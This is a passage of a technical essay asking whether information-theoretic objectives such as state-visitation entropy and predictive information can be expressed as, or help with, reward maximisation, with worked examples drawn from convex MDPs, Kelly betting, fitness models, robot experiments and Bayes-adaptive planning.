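One player chooses $\lambda$ and the other, the agent, chooses a policy. Once $\lambda$ is fixed, $f^*(\lambda)$ is a constant, so the agent's best reply is the policy that maximises an ordinary return with reward $-\lambda$.

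For state-visitation entropy, the game has a simple form:

$$H(d)=\min_q\Big[-\sum_s d(s)\log_2 q(s)\Big]$$

An opponent forecasts the agent's state with a distribution $q$, and the agent receives a reward of $-\log_2 q(s)$ for being in state $s$. This is the logarithmic score used earlier for information gain, with its sign reversed. In that case, the agent made the forecast itself and chose the one that maximised its expected reward. Here the forecast must minimise the agent's expected reward, so giving the agent an extra reporting action would not help.

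Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) had already used a procedure of this kind in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*. In each round, their algorithm measures the average occupancy of all the policies so far, sets the reward to the gradient of the objective at that point, finds a policy that does well under this reward, and adds it to the mixture of policies. For entropy, the reward for a state is $-\log_2$ of its share of visits, apart from a constant, so rarely visited states get the highest reward.

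Suppose the agent has spent 80 percent of its time in A, one of the two freely connected rooms. The reward is then 0.32 in A and 2.32 in B, so the best policy is to stay in B all the time. If this policy enters the mixture with a weight of one quarter, A's share falls to 60 percent and the rewards become 0.74 and 1.32. Repeating the step lowers A's share to 45 percent, and A then has the higher reward. With smaller weights, the mixture settles closer to an even split. At exactly 50 percent the reward is 1 in both rooms, so the final reward gives the agent no reason to split its time.

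Zahavy and colleagues show that, with suitable algorithms for both players, the distance from the optimum after $K$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{K}$. The solution is the average over all the rounds rather than the last policy. Hazan and colleagues implement this average by drawing one policy at the start of a run and following it to the end.

Whether a reward that depends on the policy counts here depends on what "reduction" means. *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2023) treats $-\log p_\pi(s)$ as a "policy-dependent" intrinsic reward, where $p_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. The average of this reward under $\pi$ equals the state-visitation entropy. The entropy can therefore be expressed through rewards for single steps, which is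 enough for a reduction by definition.

A reward computed from one policy's own state frequencies is not enough for a reduction by representation, because a representing reward has to measure all policies by the same rule. If a policy spends 80 percent of its time in A and 20 percent in B, and the reward for each state is $-\log_2$ of its frequency, the policy earns $0.8\times0.32+0.2\times2.32\approx0.72$, which is its entropy in bits. Under that same reward, a policy that always stays in B would earn 2.32, although its entropy is zero. The reward for information gain also changes as the agent learns, but a single rule, set in advance, gives that reward for every belief.

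*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) draws on an earlier distinction between two roles of reward: defining a task, and leaving "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. The changing reward in the paper by Zahavy and colleagues plays only the second role, since the task is still to maximise entropy. Their paper therefore reduces the computation, but not the goal, to reward maximisation.

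### Concave in occupancy, but not in the policy

Entropy is a concave function of occupancy, meaning that a mixture of two occupancies has at least the average of their entropies. But learning programs usually adjust action probabilities rather than occupancy, and Hazan and colleagues prove that averaging the action probabilities of two policies can produce a policy whose occupancy has less entropy than the average of the original two.

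The counterexample has six states and two actions. An agent moves from a start state to one of two middle states, then to one of three end states, left, centre or right. The left middle state leads to the left or centre end state, and the right one to the centre or right. One policy goes left with probability 1/3 at the start, always goes left from the left middle state, and goes left or right with equal probability from the right one. Its mirror image goes left with probability 2/3 at the start, goes left or right with equal probability from the left middle state, and always goes right from the right one. Both policies reach each end state a third of the time, so the entropy over end states is 1.585 bits. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that reaches the end states with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, which lowers the entropy to 1.561 bits.

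This makes entropy harder to maximise by small changes to a policy, but an ordinary return isn't concave in the policy either. If the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the centre, the two original policies would each have a return of 1/3, while the policy that averages them would have a return of only 1/4. Entropy, unlike a return, is a curved function of occupancy.

### Predictive information bends both ways

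Suppose the agent in the two freely connected rooms has a sensor that reports which room it is in. One-step predictive information is the mutual information between the current room and the next, which depends on how often each of the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB occurs. *On Study of Mutual Information and its Estimation Methods* (2021) gives the standard result that mutual information is concave in the distribution of the first variable when the rule leading from it to the second is fixed, and convex in that rule when the first distribution is fixed. A change of policy usually alters both the first distribution and the rule.

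Mutual information is neither convex nor concave in the joint distribution of successive readings. An agent that is always in room A produces only the pair AA, and one that is always in room B produces only BB, so each distribution has zero bits of mutual information. An equal mixture of the two gives AA half the time and BB half the time. The first reading then predicts the second perfectly, and the mutual information is one bit. This rules out convexity, because a convex function's value at the mixture could not exceed the average of its values at the two original distributions, which is zero here.

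Steady alternation, which produces AB and BA, also has one bit of mutual information. Combining it equally with that mixture makes all four pairs equally common, as they are when the agent tosses a coin at every step, and the mutual information falls to zero. Mutual information is therefore not concave, because a concave function could not fall below the average of the two, which is one bit.

Only two distributions have a full bit of predictive information: half AA and half BB, or half AB and half BA. A fixed reward that made both optimal would also make every distribution between them optimal, including the coin tosser's, which has the lowest possible predictive information. The changing reward does not reliably solve this problem either. Zahavy and colleagues note that their game can still be played when the objective isn't convex, but it then guarantees only a bound on the best achievable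 value. The game averages past policies, which could combine two policies with high predictive information into one with none.

They find a similar obstacle in DIAYN, an algorithm that learns a set of different behaviours, or skills. DIAYN maximises the mutual information between the skill in use and the states the agent visits, so that an observer could tell the skills apart. Maximising this quantity is not a convex MDP, although minimising it would be. DIAYN still trains each skill with a changing reward of the same form as the one in their game. A reward can therefore be useful for training even where this theory does not guarantee the best solution.

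### The axiom that entropy violates

Bowling and colleagues state their conditions for a reward as five axioms about preferences between gambles, where a gamble is a probability distribution over histories:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- Independence: P is at least as good as Q exactly when a gamble between P and any R is at least as good as the same gamble with Q in place of P.
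- Continuity: if Q lies between P and R in value, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four conditions are the usual axioms of rational choice, and they are enough for a history-based reward. A Markov reward, whose discount may vary from step to step, also requires the fifth.

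State-visitation entropy satisfies completeness and transitivity because it gives every gamble a number, and continuity because that number changes smoothly with the odds. It also satisfies the fifth axiom with a factor of 1 if the entropy is calculated from the expected number of visits to each room, because adding a visit to A at the start of either of two equally likely histories produces the same expected numbers of visits.

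Occupancy entropy violates independence. "Always A" and "always B" both have zero entropy, so they are equally good. By independence, a coin toss between the two should be as good as a coin toss between "always B" and itself, which is just "always B". But an agent that tosses a coin once and then stays in the chosen room spends half its time in each room, averaged over many runs. Its occupancy therefore has one bit of entropy, more than that of either policy alone.

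Neither a Markov reward nor one that depends on the agent's full history can reproduce this. The expected reward from the single coin toss is halfway between the expected rewards from "always A" and "always B", so the coin toss can be optimal only if both of those policies are too.

Information gain passes this test because it is an expectation over histories. An agent that tosses a coin once to choose between one LOOK at the hidden bit and one step of watching STATIC gains 0.266 bits on average, halfway between the 0.531 bits from LOOK and zero from STATIC. But information gain fails the fifth axiom if the history consists of raw observations. A single LOOK reduces uncertainty equally whether it shows 1 or 0. After an earlier LOOK that showed 1, a second 1 brings the total reduction to 0.905 bits, while a 0 brings it back to zero. The earlier LOOK therefore changes the difference between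 the two outcomes from zero to 0.905 bits, which multiplying by a factor cannot do. Including the belief in the state solves this problem, but no extra memory can restore independence to an objective that violates it.

Other goals violate independence too. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an agent that maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a limit. Whether a gamble is acceptable then depends on what it is mixed with. Such limits can also express goals that a single reward cannot. Suppose an agent gets one reward of 1 for being in A and a separate reward of 1 for being in B. Requiring an average of at least one half from each picks out exactly the agents that split their time evenly between A and B. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies.

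### Scoring each run by itself

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) object that the entropy of a policy's occupancy describes an average over infinitely many runs, while any real agent has only a finite number. They propose calculating the entropy of the visits in each run and then averaging the results. Averaging after calculating the entropy, rather than before, can change which policy is best. The order makes no difference for an ordinary reward because the return is linear in the visits.

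The table compares the two calculations, in bits, for runs of four steps in the two rooms.

| Policy | Entropy of visits pooled over many runs | Average entropy of a single run |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin once, then stay | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 1 | 0.78 |
| Alternate | 1 | 1 |

Single-run entropy is a function of the history, so a history-based reward can express it exactly. Mutti and colleagues construct one by treating each history as a state and giving the agent no reward until the last step, when the reward is the entropy of its state visits. The coin toss at the start no longer has any value, and independence holds. The number of states grows exponentially with the length of the run. For entropy alone, a count of visits to each original state would be enough, since the order of visits doesn't matter.

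In a test environment with three states and runs of six steps, the best policy for single-run entropy was deterministic but used memory, and it visited all three states equally often in every run. The best policy for pooled entropy chose at random in every state, so some of its runs visited the states unevenly. For objectives that do not change too steeply, the loss from optimising the pooled version provably disappears as the number of runs grows.

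The effect of a longer run depends on how often the agent randomises. Over a long run, an agent that tosses a coin at every step will split its time between the rooms almost evenly, but one that tosses it only once will stay in the same room throughout.

### What remains in dispute

Abel and colleagues also reach a negative result about Markov rewards, but they ask whether a reward can make a chosen set of deterministic policies optimal and all other deterministic policies worse. The two freely connected rooms are not a counterexample under this restriction, because alternating is the only deterministic policy that splits the time evenly, and a reward for changing rooms makes it the only optimal one.

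One of their counterexamples, however, applies to an agent whose goal is to vary its actions. Suppose the environment alternates between two states whatever the agent does, and the agent presses button 1 or button 2 in each. To use both buttons equally often, it must press 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, or the reverse. Any Markov reward that makes both of these policies optimal also makes the two policies that use only one button optimal, because each pair of policies, taken together, presses each button once in each state, so the two pairs have the same total return.

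Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the proportion of such sets grew as the policies within each set differed more.

Bowling and colleagues trace the two-button failure to the fifth axiom, so adding memory can fix it. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise finds that reward machines, which add a small memory to the reward rule, can express the preference for varied buttons. For example, the agent could be rewarded for pressing a different button from last time.

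The harder disagreement is about goals that violate the independence axiom, because the violation can be seen as a defect in the goal or as a limit of reward. Bowling and colleagues present their theorem as describing which goals rewards can express, assuming that people can state their goals rationally. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* accepts the theorem but questions whether all goals should satisfy its axioms. It notes that completeness rules out values that people cannot compare, such as happiness and justice, and that independence rules out some common attitudes to risk. It recommends staying open to other ways of describing goals.

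For entropy, the answer depends largely on whose experience counts. An agent that wants variety in its own experience gains nothing from a coin toss that confines it to one room. But if a designer sends out 100 robots to collect data about both rooms, and each tosses a coin once to choose its room, the fleet will probably cover both well. If we treat the fleet as a single agent whose history includes all 100 runs, a history-based reward can express the entropy of the fleet's combined visits. Tossing the coins then earns about 0.993 bits on average, slightly less than the full bit from sending exactly 50 robots to each room.

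## Does predictive information translate into reward?

No fixed reward has the same optimal policies as predictive information, but an agent that can predict its surroundings may still collect more reward than one that can't. For a gambler who reinvests his winnings, each bit of information about the coming outcome is worth exactly one doubling of his capital. In most other settings, information only sets an upper limit on the reward an agent can get. An agent that can choose what it experiences may get more reward where there is little to predict.

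### Betting on a tip

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) considered a gambler who receives tips through a noisy channel and bets at fair odds, which match the probabilities of the outcomes. He showed that the gambler's capital can grow exponentially, at a maximum rate equal to the rate at which the channel transmits information.

For example, suppose that the hidden bit is new in every round and a bookmaker pays two coins for each coin staked on its correct value. Before betting, the gambler gets one LOOK, which is right 90 percent of the time. He stakes his whole capital, with a share $q$ on the value he saw and the rest on the other value. A correct tip multiplies his capital by $2q$ and a wrong one by $2(1-q)$, so its average growth, in doublings per round, is

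$$G(q)=0.9\log_2(2q)+0.1\log_2\big(2(1-q)\big)$$

The growth rate is highest when $q$ equals the tip's reliability of 0.9. The gambler then gains 80 percent when the tip is right and loses 80 percent when it is wrong, which gives

$$0.9\times0.848-0.1\times2.322\approx0.531$$

This is exactly the information in one LOOK. At that rate, his capital grows by about 44 percent per round, or fortyfold in ten rounds. Without the tip, the best he can do is bet half on each value, which leaves his capital unchanged.

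The gambler's stakes act as a forecast, and the logarithm of the factor by which his capital grows in each round is one plus the logarithmic score of that forecast. The logarithmic reward arises because his winnings multiply from round to round, so no designer has to choose it.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The gambler wants the highest long-run growth, so he maximises the expected logarithm of his capital. If he wanted the highest expected capital, he would stake everything on the tip each time. After ten rounds he would have 357 times his starting capital on average, but a 65 percent chance of having nothing.
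- He reinvests his winnings. If he instead bets one coin per round on the indicated value, a tip that is right 90 percent of the time earns 0.8 coins per round and one that is right 75 percent of the time earns 0.5. The first tip carries 0.531 bits and the second only 0.189, so his income is not proportional to the information.
- The tip concerns the thing he is betting on. Advance knowledge of STATIC would be worth nothing here.
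- He knows how reliable the tip is. If LOOK were right only half the time and he still staked 90 percent on it, his capital would shrink by about 40 percent per round.

Kelly extended the result to arbitrary odds. As long as the gambler stakes all his capital, changing the odds changes his growth rate by the same amount with or without the tip, so the tip still adds 0.531 to it.

A second LOOK before each bet would raise the growth rate to 0.742, because the gambler can stake more when the two readings agree and divide his capital equally when they disagree. The second LOOK has no value, however, to an agent that only has to name the bit.

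### Populations as gamblers

A population that produces several types of offspring faces the same problem. A plant might live where wet and dry years are equally likely and make two types of seed. One type leaves four offspring in a wet year and none in a dry year, and the other does the reverse. If the plants make equal numbers of each type, the population doubles every year. If a cue predicts the coming year correctly 90 percent of the time, the plants do best by making 90 percent of their seeds the type suited to the predicted year. The population then grows by 1.531 doublings per year, so the cue adds 0.531.

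*Informations in models of evolutionary dynamics* (2015) gives the general formula for the best growth rate in a case like this:

$$\hat\Lambda=\Lambda^*-H(X)+I(X;Y)$$

Here $X$ is the state of the environment, $Y$ is the cue, and $\Lambda^*$ is the growth rate of a population with perfect information about the environment. In other cases, the mutual information is only an upper limit on the value of the cue. If a seed of the wrong type leaves one offspring instead of none, the population grows by 1.322 doublings per year without the cue and by 1.8 with it. The cue then adds 0.478 doublings per year, although it still carries 0.531 bits.

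The formula also subtracts the entropy of the environment. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) notes that simpler environments are easier to predict and allow higher growth. If every year were wet, the plants would make only the wet-year seed and grow by two doublings per year without information from any cue, which is faster than the plants that learn 0.531 bits every year. A population that could choose where to live would therefore often do better by avoiding uncertainty than by using information to compensate for it.

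### A minimum number of bits for each level of reward

Taylor, Tishby and Bialek (2007) consider Kelly's setting too restrictive because it assumes that payoff is proportional to the share of capital, or of the population, assigned to each possibility. In *Information and fitness*, they look for a relation between information and fitness that also holds for other payoffs.

In their model, an organism encounters varying conditions $s$ and responds with an internal state $g$. For a bacterium, $s$ might be the amount of sugar in its surroundings and $g$ the amount of an enzyme it makes. Each combination has a fitness $f(g,s)$. The organism's average fitness can exceed that of the best single response only if its response carries some information about the conditions. Without that information, it responds in the same way to all of them.

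An organism needs a minimum amount of information to reach a given average fitness. A standard algorithm can find this minimum because average fitness is linear in the probabilities $P(g\mid s)$ that describe the organism's responses, and the mutual information is convex in them. Plotting this minimum against fitness gives a curve that separates possible combinations of information and fitness from impossible ones.

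The agent receives a reward of 1 for naming the hidden bit correctly. To be right with probability $r$, its answer must share at least $1-H(r)$ bits of information with the hidden bit, where $H(r)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $r$.

| Average reward | Minimum information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.029 |
| 0.75 | 0.189 |
| 0.9 | 0.531 |
| 1 | 1 |

Raising the average reward from 0.5 to 0.6 requires very little information, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 requires almost half a bit.

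Taylor and colleagues find a similar pattern in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, using earlier measurements of how its growth depends on the sugar lactose and on a gene for digesting it. Across the conditions they considered, choosing the gene's activity well could raise the growth rate by at most 1.6 percent. The bacteria could gain about 1 percent with almost no information about the sugar, but the last 0.1 percent required well over one bit. A gene that can only be on or off carries at most one bit, so over thousands of generations, bacteria with finer control could outcompete those with a simple switch. Real genes can typically convey less than two bits, and Taylor and colleagues conjecture that this capacity is close to the minimum needed for reasonable fitness.

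Near the best possible fitness, the details of the payoff matter less. An organism that has to control $D$ genes needs another $D/2$ bits each time it halves the remaining shortfall in fitness. By extension, the paper argues that to collect a given average reward across varying conditions, an animal must represent some minimum number of bits about those conditions in its brain.

The converse does not follow. The curve gives the highest average reward an agent can get with a given amount of information. More information raises this limit but does not guarantee more reward. For example, an agent that finds out the bit and always names the opposite value has a full bit of information about it but earns nothing.

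### Only information about the future can help

The minimum also doesn't specify what the information must be about. Bialek, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Tishby (2007), in *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation*, argue that it must be about the future. An organism takes time to act on what it senses, so the payoff depends on the state of the world after the organism has formed its representation. But the representation can contain only information from the past, so that information is useful only if it helps to predict what comes next.

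Storing and processing information also has a cost, so an efficient organism should discard whatever does not help it predict. Bialek and colleagues express this as a trade-off known as the information bottleneck:

$$\max\;\big[I(X_{\text{int}};X_{\text{future}})-\lambda\,I(X_{\text{int}};X_{\text{past}})\big]$$

Here $X_{\text{int}}$ is the internal representation and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each bit it keeps about the past. They expect the representation to need far fewer bits than the full record, because the entropy of a long record grows in proportion to its length while the information it gives about the future grows more slowly.

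The step from this trade-off to fitness is the weakest part of the argument. They conjecture, but do not prove, that under reasonable conditions organisms that get the most fitness for their resources also make the best possible trade between past and future information. Their principle assigns equal value to all *predictive* information, even though they had objected to earlier theories of efficient coding for valuing all information equally. A regularly blinking light may be as predictable as the movements of an animal's prey, but only the prey is worth tracking.

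*Predictive information in a sensory population* (2013) tested the principle on the retina by estimating how much the activity of its cells reveals about the future of a visual stimulus. It reports that the cells represent predictive information efficiently, perhaps nearly optimally. This supports the principle as an account of how an eye encodes what it receives, but the experiment did not test whether an animal seeks out predictable things to look at.

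The difference matters because an organism can improve its predictions either by extracting more predictive information from the readings it receives, as the bottleneck requires, or by acting so that the readings contain more. Maximising one-step predictive information, $I(X_t;X_{t+1})$, favours the second, and Bialek and colleagues' argument does not imply that acting this way will increase reward.

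### More predictive information, less reward

Suppose the agent in the two freely connected rooms receives a reward of 1 for each step in A and nothing in B. Its sensor shows which room it is in.

| Policy | Average reward | One-step predictive information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 |
| Alternate between A and B | 0.5 | 1 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 0 |

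The policy with the highest reward has no predictive information, because its readings never vary. This agent would get half as much reward if it maximised predictive information instead.

This does not contradict the minimum of Taylor and colleagues, which is zero bits here because the reward is always in A and conditions never vary. If the reward were in a randomly chosen room at each step, the agent would need one bit about the reward's location to earn 1 instead of 0.5. If the agent were instead rewarded for changing rooms, alternating would maximise both predictive information and reward.

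One response is to pursue both at once. As Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2016), in *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents*, recount, Susanne Still and Doina Precup argued in 2012 for policies that achieve a task objective and also allow high predictive power, which should make the world both interesting and exploitable. A simple objective of this kind is

$$J(\pi)+\alpha\,I(X_t;X_{t+1})$$

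where $J(\pi)$ is here the average reward per step and $\alpha$ sets the value of a bit.

The policy that maximises the weighted sum of reward and predictive information need not maximise either one. In the rooms where only A gives reward, staying in A and alternating both score 1 if $\alpha=0.5$. An agent that repeatedly spends 80 steps in A and then 20 in B scores higher. Its average reward is 0.8 and its predictive information is about 0.587 bits, because the room varies but is usually the same as one step earlier. Its total is therefore $0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.587 \approx 1.09$.

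A smaller weight reduces this effect but does not remove it. For any positive $\alpha$, some policy that makes rare but extended visits to B scores higher than always staying in A, which is optimal for the original reward. This is because when an agent almost never leaves A, a little more variety adds a lot of entropy for each step of reward it gives up. At $\alpha=0.1$, the best policies spend only about one step in a thousand in B, so adding predictive information to a reward can be nearly harmless even when it changes the optimal policy.

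### When the reward is energy

Predicting the future also uses physical resources. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, note that theories based on predictive information or empowerment include the benefits of information but not, explicitly, the energy it requires. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, analyse how well an agent should predict when its only reward is energy.

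At each step, the agent receives an observation on a physical carrier, such as a particle that can be in one of two positions, and replaces it with an action. The agent also has a memory $M_t$. The second law of thermodynamics allows it to extract work, meaning usable energy, when its operation leaves the carrier and memory more disordered. Its maximum average work per step is

$$W=\big\langle H(A_t\mid M_t)-H(O_t\mid M_t)\big\rangle$$

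where $A_t$ is the action, $O_t$ is the observation that follows, and the brackets denote a long-run average. The unit is $k_BT\ln2$, the energy equivalent of one bit at temperature $T$. The agent does best if its memory predicts the observation well but reveals little about the action.

If actions do not affect observations, these aims are compatible. For any memory size, the agents that extract the most work are exactly those that choose actions at random without remembering them and predict observations as well as their memory allows.

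The aims can conflict when an action changes what the agent observes, because predicting the result may require remembering the action. In one environment, action 0 always produces observation 0, while action 1 produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A maximally predictive agent has to remember which action it took, so the first term is zero and it can't extract any work. An agent that chooses both actions equally often and forgets them extracts 0.189 units of work per step. The agent that extracts the most work also forgets its actions, but chooses action 0 about 71 percent of the time and extracts 0.272 units per step.

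Fiderer and colleagues use this environment to prove that the most predictive agents and the most efficient ones can be entirely different. They describe predictive agents as "generally inefficient" when actions affect observations, but their theorem only shows this for at least one environment. Their other main example has a parameter $r$ for the strength of this effect. At $r=0$, actions have no effect, and predictive agents extract the maximum work, one third of a unit. For $r$ between 0 and 1, numerical optimisation found agents that forget part of the past and extract more work than any maximally predictive agent. At $r=1$, the action removes all randomness from the next observation, and predictive agents are optimal again.

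An even simpler environment returns each action unchanged as the next observation. Every agent extracts zero work there, so a predictive agent is as efficient as any other. Maximal prediction can therefore remain optimal even when actions have observable consequences. In the main example, it was not optimal when the agent only partly controlled its observations.

Prediction also means something different in the theorem than in the two-room example. In the theorem, an agent is maximally predictive if its memory keeps everything from the past that would help it predict the next observation. An agent that always stays in room A meets this condition without any memory, although its predictive information is zero. The result therefore limits the value of remembering everything predictive, but does not directly test agents that seek varied but predictable experience. It also does not include rewards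 such as food, and Fiderer and colleagues leave agents with their own goals to future work.

### Experiments with robots

Simulated robots have provided a more direct test of whether one-step predictive information helps an agent obtain an external reward. Interest in this question came partly from experiments without such a reward. In *Higher coordination with less control*, Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009) simulated chains of two-wheeled robots that were physically connected but could not communicate. Each controller adjusted its policy to increase the predictive information of its wheel speeds. The robots learned to move together, and they coordinated better when each wheel had its own controller than when each robot had one controller for both wheels. The researchers hoped that a robot could later use regularities discovered this way to perform a task.

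Zahedi and colleagues (2013) tested this hope in three experiments. They added a bonus for predictive information to an external reward and compared this bonus with one for the entropy of the sensor readings alone. The learning algorithm tried random variations of a neural network's settings and moved towards those that scored better.

In the first experiment, a cart had to swing a pole upright and keep it there. It received a reward only when the pole was within five degrees of vertical, and the reward was larger near the centre of the track. The task is similar to staying in A, since a balanced pole produces almost constant readings. The researchers ran each setting 100 times, with 10,000 updates per run. A bonus for predictive information sped up learning during roughly the first 4,000 updates, but the differences were not significant. After that, the largest bonus, worth 5 percent of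 the maximum external reward, did worse than no bonus. A bonus for entropy alone improved both learning speed and final performance at every weight tested.

The second experiment used a six-legged robot with a controller already known to be suitable for walking. The robot was rewarded for the distance it travelled. It learned to walk within 250 updates, and neither bonus made a noticeable difference in 100 runs per setting.

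The third experiment placed a similar robot in a walled trap, with a general-purpose controller that had 156 adjustable settings. The robot received no reward unless it ended the run outside the trap. The table shows roughly how many updates it needed to learn to get 5 metres beyond the trap, with and without a 1 percent bonus, averaged over 30 runs.

| Wall height | No bonus | 1 percent bonus |
|---|---|---|
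| No wall | 500 | 250 |
| 0.1 m | 1,100 | 350 |
| 0.2 m | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The bonus helped most when the external reward was hardest to find. But robots with a bonus ended up performing no better than those without one, and sometimes worse, and entropy worked about as well as predictive information. Zahedi and colleagues attribute entropy's success to exploration. Most small changes to the controller initially brought no external reward, and a bonus for varied movement kept the robot trying new things until it got past this stage. They advised against adding one-step predictive information to a reward in general, and suggested reducing its weight over time or combining the two in another way.

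Montúfar and colleagues tried multiplying them. Their simulated robot, Svenja, had six unequal legs and 24 controllable joint movements, and its external reward was forward speed. The total reward at each step was based on

$$r_t=r_{\text{speed},t}^{\,\xi}\;r_{\text{PI},t}^{\,1-\xi}$$

where $r_{\text{PI},t}$ estimates predictive information from the last 100 readings and $\xi$ sets the importance of speed. They squared this product in the main experiment and ran 30 training runs for each of five values of $\xi$, with about 30,000 updates per run. Robots trained with $\xi=0.75$ reached the highest speeds. With speed alone, some runs did well, but more than half made no significant progress. When predictive information had a weight of 75 percent or more, the robots did not learn to move fast.

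The paper suggests that predictive information smooths out local optima, which are policies that no small change improves even though much better ones exist. It suggests that the best policies are not smoothed out because fast walking also has high predictive information. Speed and predictive information were strongly correlated during training, at 0.79. This would not hold for every task. In the two rooms, an agent that stays in A has zero predictive information, so its product is zero, while an agent that alternates scores 0.5.

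The 2016 study's more favourable result is more likely due to its task than to multiplication, since its supplement reports a similar benefit from a weighted sum. Walking needs varied, rhythmic joint movements, unlike balancing a pole. The 2013 robot also had to walk, but it learned so easily that a bonus had little to improve. The studies also used different learning algorithms and controllers, so comparing them can't isolate a single cause.

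Their results also contradict each other less than their conclusions do. In both, predictive information helped robots that otherwise had trouble getting started. The 2013 study emphasised final performance, whereas the 2016 study stopped training after a fixed amount of computation, when some robots were still improving. The 2016 study also didn't compare predictive information with entropy alone, so it does not show whether predictability contributed anything beyond varied movement.

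Experiments with simulated evolution have also had mixed results. Montúfar and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Mikhail Prokopenko and others in which a snake-like robot moved more robustly when selection favoured predictive information as well as distance. Montúfar's group also reports that *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* (2015) found no substantial benefit from multiplying fitness by predictive information in a simpler two-dimensional world.

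Memory may explain some of this variation. According to *The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011), predictive information is a good proxy for fitness in navigation if the agent responds only to its current sensor readings, and selecting for it instead of fitness can produce appropriate behaviour. When memory also influences decisions, measures of how the brain integrates information track fitness better. One-step predictive information compares only consecutive readings, so it does not capture the benefit of remembering where food was ten steps ago.

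## Does a reward maximiser already seek information?

The simulated robots learned by trial and error and never planned what to find out, so a bonus for predictive information could help them. An agent that works out in advance how its beliefs might change, and how much reward it could get by acting on the new beliefs, seeks useful information without a bonus. It will give up external reward to make an observation, up to the amount it expects the observation to add. That amount depends on the decision the agent faces, not on the number of bits, so the agent may stop looking while there is still something to learn.

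### Planning over future beliefs

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) describes an agent that does not know which environment it is in. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define its state as a pair: the physical state $s$ and the history $h$ of everything the agent has done and seen. From the history and a prior, the agent computes a probability for each possible environment. The reward $r(s,h,a)$ is the expected external reward under those probabilities, and the best achievable value is

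$$V(s,h)=\max_a\Big[r(s,h,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s',h')\Big]$$

The equation has no term that rewards information, but its expectation is over the histories that action $a$ could produce, so it takes into account what the agent may learn by acting.

Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food in the area, but one time in ten a nearby bush is better. Crawling there uses energy. If the discount factor is high enough, the caterpillar should check the bush, because it can stay there if the bush is better and return to the weed for good if it isn't. If the discount factor is low, it should eat where it is. It may then spend its life on the worse plant, although it acted optimally given what it knew. An agent that explores optimally for reward may therefore never learn the best policy for its environment.

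Exact planning of this kind is rarely feasible. If an agent faces ten levers with unknown chances of paying out, there are about 69 billion possible tallies of wins and losses after 20 pulls. Thompson sampling takes less computation. It draws one environment at random from the agent's belief and acts as if it were the real one. Ambrogioni (2021), in *Knowledge Is Reward*, points out that such an agent cannot learn to ask a question or consult a map, because neither is worth doing in an environment the agent already knows. It would therefore never LOOK in the room with the hidden bit.

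### The price of a LOOK

Suppose again that the agent receives 1 for naming the hidden bit correctly and 0 otherwise. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to the bit being 1, its best answer earns $\max(p,1-p)$ on average. The table shows what each LOOK adds if the agent decides in advance how many to take.

| LOOK | Expected reward afterwards | Reward added | Information added (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
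| First | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.531 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0 | 0.211 |
| Third | 0.972 | 0.072 | 0.120 |
| Fourth | 0.972 | 0 | 0.060 |

As before, the first LOOK is worth up to 0.4, and a second is worth nothing if it is the last one allowed. A third gives fewer bits of information than the second but adds more reward.

This is because $\max(p,1-p)$ is V-shaped, with its lowest point at $p=0.5$. After one LOOK that showed a 1, the agent is at $p=0.9$. A second LOOK takes it to 0.988 or back to 0.5, both on the same straight arm of the V, so the average of $\max(p,1-p)$ stays at 0.9. An observation has value to this agent only if it could take $p$ past 0.5 and so change the answer. Negative entropy, by contrast, curves everywhere, so every LOOK yields some information.

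Changing the reward changes how much a LOOK is worth to the agent, but not how much information it carries. With a prize of 100, the first LOOK is worth up to 40 and still carries 0.531 bits. If the logarithmic score replaces the prize, the second LOOK is worth 0.211, which equals the number of bits it carries.

It can be worth continuing after the first LOOK even when a second LOOK alone would not raise the expected reward. Two further LOOKs together raise it by 0.072, because the third can break a tie when the first two disagree. When the first two agree, which happens 82 percent of the time, the agent can skip the third. It then makes only 1.18 further LOOKs on average for the same gain, so it should continue if each one reduces its reward by less than $0.072/1.18\approx0.061$. An agent that considered only the next LOOK would stop however small that reduction was.

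The threshold is still 0.061 if the agent can look as often as it likes. If the penalty per look is between about 0.008 and 0.061, the agent should stop as soon as one value leads by two readings. Its answer is then right 98.8 percent of the time, and 0.095 bits of uncertainty remain. An agent rewarded only for information, with no penalty for looking, would keep looking.

### Knowledge and position

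Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a state in a BAMDP into two parts:

$$V(s,h)=\underbrace{V(s,h)-V(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}}+\underbrace{V(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

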